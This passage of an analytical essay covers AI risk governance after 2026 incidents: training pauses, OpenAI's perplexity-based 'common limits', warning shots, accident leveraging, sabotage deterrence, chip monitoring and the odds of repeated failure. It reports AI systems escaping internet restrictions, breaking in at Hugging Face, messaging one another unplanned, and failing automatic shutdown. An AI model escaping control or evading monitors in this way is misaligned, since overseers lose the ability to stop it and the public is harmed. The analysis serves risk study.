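Developers also began to argue publicly that the whole industry should slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" of improvement, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both quotations appear in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), an article hostile to the companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also wrote on 12 September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

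According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Neither company made a binding promise to slow down. A company can bring in evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

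On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific rule. Developers would agree on *common limits* and not train models beyond the first of them until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as *tokens*, usually words or pieces of words. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that it assigned to the N tokens that actually came next, then

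log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's own scores on its main evaluation set, where a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw large advances in hacking and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The measure is appealing because developers could use it to agree on a stopping point before anyone finds out what a model beyond it can do.

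The formula divides by the number of tokens, which makes scores hard to compare because companies split text in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −80 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 115 scores 0.70. Only the second model would appear to have reached the zone that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, as long as everyone used the same text.

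Enforcement is a bigger gap. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki accepted that publishing the scores lets competitors see where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams that know one another's positions take more risks, so publishing scores without a binding limit could make the race more dangerous.

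Some employees want to go further than their executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources who spoke to the press are unlikely to be a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how many employees wanted training to stop.

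Another option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but it wouldn't have prevented the incidents at Hugging Face in July or at OpenAI in September, because unreleased models were the main cause of both. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Did competition win?

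Much of the record fits the argument that competition makes developers build again. Every general halt to training ended within weeks, and the developer itself decided when it was safe to continue. No developer stopped developing frontier models for good, and newer models later went on sale. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut and advertised a result in which the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model.

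But OpenAI stopped in August and again in September while its rival continued, which the simplest version of the argument rules out, and no law forced it to. The second pause was broader, even though the incident behind it was much less harmful. OpenAI gave up one model during training, withheld another that it had finished, and accepted lasting restrictions on how it trains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, slow releases.

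The restarts within weeks are only weak evidence that competition makes developers resume whatever they find. Developers who resume only when they think the danger is under control would also be likely to restart that quickly after incidents this mild. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a restart is 95% if the first view is right and 80% if the second is. Someone who started out undecided between the two views would then raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 54%.

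The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra could be stronger evidence. If a developer driven by competition would do that 20% of the time and a cautious one 50% of the time, the probability of the competitive view falls to 32%. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by withholding the model, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement ready within weeks. If a competitive developer would therefore have withheld it 40% of the time instead of 20%, the result is 49%, almost where the calculation began.

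The two training pauses totaled 25 days. Open models were about four months behind the closed leaders in early 2026, so OpenAI could stop for 25 days without losing its lead over them, though closed rivals were closer. A pause that let a competitor overtake the developer would be a much better test of restraint, and none of the completed pauses clearly let that happen. Anthropic's delay could become such a test if Amodei decides in January that safety has not improved enough and extends the delay while OpenAI keeps training.

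Developers' motives matter less for P(rebuilding) than for the second factor, the chance that the new system also fails. Cautious and competitive developers both resumed, so after incidents of this size somebody looks almost certain to build a comparable or stronger system within a year. But a developer that restarts because it has repaired the fault is safer than one that restarts under competitive pressure. The September escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

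## Could a bad enough failure lead to a lasting stop?

The AI incidents of 2026 stopped some training for a few weeks, but they killed nobody. A disaster that killed thousands might change what voters and governments want, and that possibility is the best reason to doubt that the next pause would be just as short. If every government able to block a powerful system banned it and kept the ban in place, rebuilding would be unlikely, however cheap training became.

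Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would need decision-makers who believe AI is extremely dangerous, think the danger outweighs the benefits, and can act together. They see three ways this could happen. People might reason their way to a ban, much as they came to abolish slavery. Future AI systems might persuade people to adopt one, perhaps because those systems do not want to build improved versions of themselves. Or people might become convinced after accidents.

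### How an accident could produce a ban

An accident could settle the argument about whether the danger is real. In a 2024 interview quoted in the paper, Anthropic's Amodei recalled that governments redirected whole industries to their own purposes during the world wars because everyone understood there was an emergency. With AI, he said, "we don't have an emergency."

A bad enough failure could also help governments coordinate. Even if they all want to stop, they have to agree on what to stop. A *Schelling point* is an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. For example, two friends separated in a strange city might both go to the main station. If a system caused a disaster by copying itself across the internet, a ban on systems with that ability would be the obvious proposal. In a stag hunt, having an obvious proposal could be enough to tip both sides towards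 stopping.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a lasting stop only if it is big enough, an AI system clearly caused it, and no easy change to the system would have prevented it. The break-in at Hugging Face was too small, and it probably didn't meet the last condition either, since OpenAI could point to weak isolation and strengthen it.

Size involves a trade-off, because larger accidents are more persuasive but also rarer. The figures below are invented, and cover ten years.

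| Deaths | Chance of such an accident | Chance that it would lead to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Thousands | 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Millions | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

If the three rows are independent, the chance of a ban by any of these routes is about 4%. Most of that comes from the middle row, even though an accident that killed millions would be four times as likely to lead to a ban. Someone who thinks thousands of deaths would be as likely to lead to a ban as millions would put the total at about 11%, so much of the disagreement is about how people would react to a mid-sized disaster.

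A near-accident might be enough if people believed only luck had saved them. The paper also mentions that supporters of a ban could fake an accident, though if anyone exposed the fraud, the next real warning would be much easier to dismiss.

There is a little evidence on how much a warning without deaths would change people's views. In one study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk and looked for the findings that would most change their minds. The strongest would be an outside evaluator's discovery that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Few people would give up a valuable technology over a 1% risk they regard as speculative.

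### Eight tests for a warning shot

In 2026, some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development listed eight criteria a warning shot would have to meet to lead to effective action. They considered several kinds of event, including a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help and an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The table summarizes their reasoning about these two.

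| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could well happen | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible afterwards | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | It happens over a short time | Yes | Doubtful, after many smaller attacks |
| Unexpected | It makes people revise their beliefs | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
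| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was responsible | Doubtful | Very likely |
| Backlash | People turn against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | A policy is ready and has advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but people might never connect it to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they don't know where the 1918 influenza began. A pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence would probably be in an AI company's records, but the company might have deleted them or might keep quiet. If the culprit had run an open-weight model, there might be no company records.

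Even if the culprit were clear, people would probably want AI's help developing vaccines and detecting the next outbreak. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and governments have still done surprisingly little about affordable precautions such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI companies carried on.

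An infrastructure attack is almost the opposite case. Attackers already use AI so widely that it would almost certainly play some part, and investigators may be able to recognise its involvement from the speed of the attack. But it is harder for such an attack to surprise people. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, which made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, made a much stronger impression. It never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped pumping and drivers queued for petrol. The difference suggests that disruption to daily life impresses people more than technical sophistication does.

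A backlash is doubtful here too. Hackers used Anthropic's Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign in 2025, and Anthropic then argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile government were behind an attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that government.

The advocates conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should act now. They wanted a halt before they drew up the list, and a long list of requirements makes any single event look inadequate. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria independently, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But the criteria are not independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to be a surprise. A response could probably also follow an event that missed one or two of them.

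There may also be several warning shots. If there are five, each with an independent 17% chance of leading to a lasting stop, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. This estimate is too optimistic, because each incident that passes without a response makes the next less surprising.

### Would people blame the right technology?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that even a clear disaster would lead people to stop the most dangerous research. In the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to switch it off. On their view, if people survive an AI disaster, a much weaker system must have caused it, and people may draw conclusions only about weaker systems.

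AI companies could use a disaster as a reason to build a stronger system. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, the companies could reply that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, the companies could say that the chatbot was too stupid to notice and that a more intelligent one would have refused.

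Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect the warnings to grow steadily with the danger. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence might do no more than make a feeble attempt to escape from a laboratory, and people will be used to such attempts by the time a later system makes a competent one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that points the other way. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had wanted to do so for years and used the attacks as an opportunity. Politicians already worried about superintelligence could similarly use a disaster caused by a weak system to ban much stronger ones. The public might not care about the difference between the two. This makes preparation more important than the exact kind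 of AI that fails, and Yudkowsky and Soares also advise preparing.

### The Sputnik reaction

A shock can also make governments speed up. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but most had not been very worried. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". But the public saw that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also be able to carry a nuclear warhead to America.

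Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into teaching science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had received only $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its early champion Vannevar Bush had proposed. By 1959 its budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik.

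Sputnik was sudden, visceral and a surprise to the public, and nobody doubted which technology was responsible. It met most of the eight criteria for a good warning shot, but it produced enthusiasm for rockets rather than a backlash against them. A ban therefore needs public opposition to the technology as well as public attention.

Whether a shock leads to restrictions or to more powerful systems probably depends on whose system causes it and whether that system was under control. If an American model escaped from its developer and damaged American hospitals, it would look like an accident, which tends to lead to restrictions. If the Chinese government ordered a model to do the same damage, Americans would be more likely to demand a better model of their own. Military successes are especially unlikely to lead to restraint. Ukraine's general staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties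 by up to 30%, and people who hear that will want their own army to have them.

Some people who worry about AI think such comparisons are too pessimistic. Politicians could usually survive the disasters they failed to prevent, but a powerful enough AI system could kill them too. If politicians understood this, they might treat AI like a possible war and act before a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone had exploded one. Governments built them anyway, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on the terms and built enormous arsenals.

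### Accident leveraging

Most AI safety research aims to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this work has a hidden downside if a ban is the most likely way for humanity to survive. In their *Crucial Scenario*, somebody develops an AI system in 2030 that can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody acts to halt AI development. By 2040 companies have built a system that can get past the safety technology, and it destroys humanity.

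Some invented figures show why the scenario is troubling. Suppose the city's destruction would kill 100,000 people but make a lasting ban 1 percentage point more likely, and that a ban would reduce the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. The disaster would then reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, 80 times the number killed in the disaster.

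The result depends entirely on the 1-point increase in the chance of a ban, which nobody can measure. If the disaster instead set off a Sputnik-style race and made a ban 1 point less likely, preventing it would save the city and another 8 million lives on average. Since we don't know which way governments would react, the calculation is a very poor reason to let a known disaster happen. Cappelen and colleagues don't argue for letting one happen either. They point out that preventing a particular accident certainly avoids the direct harm but may barely affect the chance of a ban.

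Cappelen and colleagues recommend *accident leveraging*, which means working to make it more likely that an accident, if one happens, leads to a ban on dangerous research. In the table of invented accidents above, doubling each accident's chance of leading to a ban would raise the total chance of a ban from about 4% to almost 8%, without any additional accidents. Supporters could draft laws in advance, for example. They also suggest holding the whole industry responsible, because blaming a few bad companies would leave the others free to continue.

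Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that the strategy involves letting accidents happen. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also question whether the strategy would work, since a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, leaving no accident to use in arguing for a ban. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they demanded action afterwards.

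In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say their proposal doesn't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. Someone typically allows harm in that sense when they are expected to help and know they could have prevented it. They add that in a looser sense everyone allows accidents all the time, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

This reply is a good defence of people who prepare for a disaster they cannot prevent. A campaigner who drafts a fire-safety law and presents it after the next big fire hasn't allowed the fire. It works less well for the original paper's other suggestion that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer liability to licensing because licensing would prevent more accidents. A legislator who chose liability for that reason would be deliberately choosing more accidents, and preventing accidents is a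 large part of what people expect of legislators.

### Job losses instead of accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about unemployment. If AI put many people out of work quickly, trade unions could unite workers who would never join a campaign about superintelligence, and some employers facing ruin might support them. Companies could not easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical glitch. Unions might also cooperate across borders better than the small groups now campaigning on AI safety.

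The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, new ones can replace them, governments can make small concessions and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

They admit this is ethically dubious but consider it better than letting accidents happen, because society generally accepts that businesses may replace workers with machines. They also say it could make things worse by leaving more skilled people unemployed and willing to misuse AI, bringing authoritarian governments to power or increasing the risk of war. The campaign would need some people to speed up automation and others to organise the resulting anger, and it might collapse if the public found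 out.

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a society permanently banning automation in some field because of labour unrest. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under an old law that Cappelen and colleagues attribute partly to worries about automation, but that is much narrower than a global ban. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. Rapid automation would also make economies more dependent on AI, which would make a ban more painful.

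Another difficulty is that workers lose their jobs when companies use AI, so a ban on using it at work would give them most of what they want. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that such a ban would probably be temporary and that investors would keep funding research in the meantime. When the ban ended, companies could introduce much stronger systems all at once. To make rebuilding less likely, the movement would have to keep pushing for a ban on research after winning the protection its members needed.

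### What a lasting stop would need

Anger might sustain a ban for its first few years. After that, the ban has to survive changes of government and the retirement of everyone who remembers the disaster. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years.

Inspectors would need a definite line to enforce. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to check than a ban on "dangerous" or "general" systems, but better algorithms would gradually undermine it. Suppose the law allows training runs up to a hundredth of the size needed for a dangerous system. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of r each year, legal runs become large enough after

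t = ln 100 ÷ ln r years

At r = 3, close to the historical estimate for language models, the limit would fail after about 4.2 years. If the ban also disrupted research enough to bring r down to 1.3, the limit would last about 17.6 years. For it to last 50 years, r would have to stay below 1.1. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better algorithms, and either step would affect many people who did not intend to build anything dangerous.

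Chips are the most practical thing to monitor. Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in which each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. Developers would keep records of how they had trained their models, and inspectors would check those records against the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Cappelen and colleagues mention a more drastic version, in which governments ban production of any chip that could train a sufficiently powerful model.

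Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that a snapshot always reveals the violation and that the country has declared all its chips. The sample would miss chips in a hidden data centre, so the scheme also has to track sales.

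Catching a violator achieves little unless other countries respond. They could stop selling it chips or restrict its trade, but those measures work slowly, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept them. Since a single violation could end the ban, the response has to stop the project as well as punish the violator. Countries would therefore have to consider force as well as treaties.

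### A treaty or the threat of sabotage

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a treaty like the one banning chemical weapons. An article from NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, argues that AI is unsuited to this kind of arms control. Inspectors can count missiles against a limit, but AI is a general-purpose technology with many ordinary uses. The article also argues that countries would cheat, as Germany did on the Treaty of Versailles, and that China would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up. Chip monitoring partly answers the first objection, since inspectors can count chips. Cheating is harder to address, because a country that is behind has the most to gain from it.

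In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an arrangement that doesn't require a treaty at first. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligent system that could dominate or destroy that power. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try building one. They call the situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, countries threaten to disable a project before it is finished, whereas the Cold War threat was retaliation after an attack.

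*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to tampering that spoils a rival's model, and finally to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the main trigger for sabotage would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), several countries can each sabotage a project, so the most alarmed one decides for everybody. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic one decides. It favours restraint, but the most nervous government, or the one with the worst information, may start a conflict.

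Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined country. It loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10. The country then expects to gain by trying unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If failure also brought sanctions that caused a loss of 100, a 45% chance would be enough to deter it. MAIM therefore probably needs penalties beyond sabotage.

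Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't prevent every attempt. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence as a way to reduce danger, but they concede that a country might still build the system.

Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies could count chips and data centres and still miss a new algorithm, as American officials seem to have done before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A rival could also mistakenly attack a country that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service. If two countries each had a 1% chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least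 one such attack in 30 years would be about 45%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, since racing also raises the risk of escalation, but adds that deterrence works only if the important governments already believe in it. A leader who doesn't realise that rivals consider a project intolerable will not be deterred from starting it.

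Critics also disagree about how quickly the danger would appear. The researcher David Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely. They say Oscar Delaney and Wildeford object, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this objection because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. But the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

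Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years for countries to agree on a more stable arrangement, which would include data centre inspections and checks on where chips are. MAIM would lead to a lasting stop only if that agreement followed. They argue that wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and disable a forbidden project, so a treaty needs the threat of sabotage behind it. Inspections are just as necessary to that threat, because they would reduce the number of mistaken attacks.

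Others at RAND would rather avoid threats of preventive attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that rivals restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), hoping it would discourage conflict over AI. Their strategy aims to avoid disrupting American AI development, so even if it made war less likely, it would leave the chance of another powerful system being built about the same.

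## How likely is the next system to fail too?

Developers resumed training within weeks of the 2026 incidents, and most technologies in the historical record continued after their disasters. If someone builds another powerful AI system, the chance of a second major failure depends on how many new systems follow and how risky each one is.

Let p be the chance that one system causes a major failure. If p is the same for every system and the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one of n systems fails has the same form as in the unilateralist's curse:

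P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each system independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 40% for ten systems and 64% for twenty. The 5% figure is illustrative.

Now suppose developers learn from each system and the risk halves every time, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of these risks, so it stays below 10% however many systems follow. The table compares this with slower learning and with growing danger.

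| Each new system's risk | Ten systems | Twenty systems | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth each time | 57% | 96% | 100% |
| Stays at 5% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Halves each time | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Making each system safer than the last may not be enough to prevent another failure. Suppose the risk is 5% for the first system, 5%/2 for the second, 5%/3 for the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a failure is eventually certain, although the chance of at least one in the first thousand systems is only 31%. Optimists and pessimists disagree about which row is closest to the truth, and so about whether developers learn faster than new capabilities create new dangers.

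### Estimating risk from a short record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of an event from a few past trials. If s systems out of n have failed, his *rule of succession* puts the chance that the next one fails at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts those probabilities using the record. This is the same as adding two imaginary systems to the record, one that failed and one that didn't. With one failure in twenty systems, the estimate is 2/22, or about 9%.

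Laplace's rule also gives an estimate when no failure has been observed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The rule would still give a fifth model a 1 in 6 chance (17%) of sabotaging the research. That is probably too high, because the rule assumes that a 90% rate of sabotage is as likely as a 1% rate before any testing, and few people would agree. But four models are too few to rule out a fairly high rate.

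The bigger problem is deciding which systems to count. Suppose one of twenty frontier models has failed, which puts the estimate at 9%. If only four of the twenty could carry out a long cyberattack unaided, and the failed model was one of them, counting only those four raises the estimate to 2/6, or 33%. Counting 500 language models of every size lowers it to 0.4%. The four are more like the next system but are a tiny sample, and most of the 500 could never have caused serious harm. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, may not count as a major one. If it is the only candidate among the twenty, leaving it out halves the estimate to 4.5%.

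### Bottlenecks, perfection and fluctuation

Pessimists think the risk can't keep falling. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety techniques pass through *bottlenecks*, points where safety depends on something fallible. A person who has to approve an AI system's use of a weapon may miss a dangerous request, a shutdown switch may not work, and monitoring software may contain its programmers' mistakes. Suppose the risk starts at 5% and halves with each new system, but bottlenecks keep it from falling below 1%. The chance of at least one failure is then 23% after twenty systems and 65% after a hundred. If the risk kept halving, that chance would stay below 10%.

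Several independent checks can do better than any one of them. If two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But some safeguards work only if every part does. If three parts each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all three work only about 86% of the time. When an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, the monitoring worked, but the automatic stop did not and staff hesitated.

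A second obstacle, the *perfection barrier*, is that surviving for thousands of years alongside systems that could destroy humanity requires almost perfect safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare this to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has measured whether the last improvements in AI safety are that much harder than the first.

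Stronger AI may help with safety research too, but Cappelen and his co-authors argue that even if safety and danger grow at the same average rate, one will sometimes get ahead of the other. They call this *equilibrium fluctuation*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the annual risk is 0.1% in the nine years out of ten when safety is ahead, and 5% in the tenth, when it is behind. Over a century, the chance of at least one disaster is about 45%, nearly all of it from the ten bad years.

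These arguments are about destruction over thousands of years. They are weaker over a decade, when safeguards only have to be good enough. But a major failure requires a much smaller mistake than human extinction does. If near-perfect safety is out of reach, we should expect some major failures even if humanity survives all of them.

Better safety could even make the next failure worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail, safety measures that delay the failure may mean that a more powerful system fails. They offer this as a puzzle and discuss several possible solutions. Developers might limit the damage, as a net would for the climber, or learn enough from one bad failure to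 prevent others.

The argument also assumes that another failure is certain. If the risk halves with each new system, failure can remain unlikely however long development continues. But expected harm depends on the damage a failure would do as well as its probability. If a new system is half as likely to fail but would do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by 50%.

### Normal accidents

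The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar conclusion about older technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't quickly understand. In a system with *tight coupling*, steps follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that people have trouble stopping a fault from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a muddle in one department rarely disrupts the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

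Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems would sooner or later have a serious accident, when several small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Operators also face conflicting demands, because they need to improvise on the spot when a system is complex but follow central orders at once when it is tightly coupled.

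Large groups of AI agents are complex in Perrow's sense. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents messaged one another, which the company had not planned for. The September escape also combined several small faults. But AI systems are usually less tightly coupled than nuclear reactors. A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, which is why the loss of cooling water at Three Mile Island was so dangerous. A model stops when its chips stop, and a developer can usually halt a training run without harming anyone. This slack would disappear if the model had copied itself elsewhere, or if hospitals and power grids could not work without it.

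Critics complain that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so his followers can call almost any disaster a normal accident afterwards. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned whether the theory even fits Three Mile Island. In September 1977, 18 months before that accident, a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling water by mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. On this account, the accident happened because of a failure to pass on a known lesson.

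### Organisations that learn

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with surprisingly few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied air traffic control and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When things happen quickly, whoever is closest to the problem takes charge, which partly resolves Perrow's conflict between improvising and following orders.

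The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found more dangerous near misses than the official record suggested, and the organisations involved had reasons to hide them. He concluded that Perrow's more pessimistic theory fitted the evidence better. AI companies have a further disadvantage because they replace their main product every few months, and habits that suited the old model may not suit the new one. A carrier crew, by contrast, repeats much the same operation thousands of times.

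Commercial aviation is the best example of learning on a large scale. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk therefore halved about every nine years. Part of the improvement came from better engines, radar and collision warnings, and part from systematic investigation. Countries publish what they learn from crashes, and pilots can report near misses confidentially.

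But investigators have to find the actual cause. A British Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight in January 1954. Engineers changed everything they thought might have caused it, and flights resumed in March. Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until it split, and showed that the metal had cracked from fatigue.

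Halving the risk every nine years is also much slower than halving it with every model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. If four frontier models appeared each year and AI safety improved at aviation's pace, the risk would halve once every 36 models. If the first model's risk were 5%, the chance of at least one failure would climb to about 93% in the long run. AI developers may learn faster than crash investigators, because they can keep complete logs and rerun a failure thousands of times. But they would have to learn dozens of times faster to match the bottom row of the table.

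### Shared flaws

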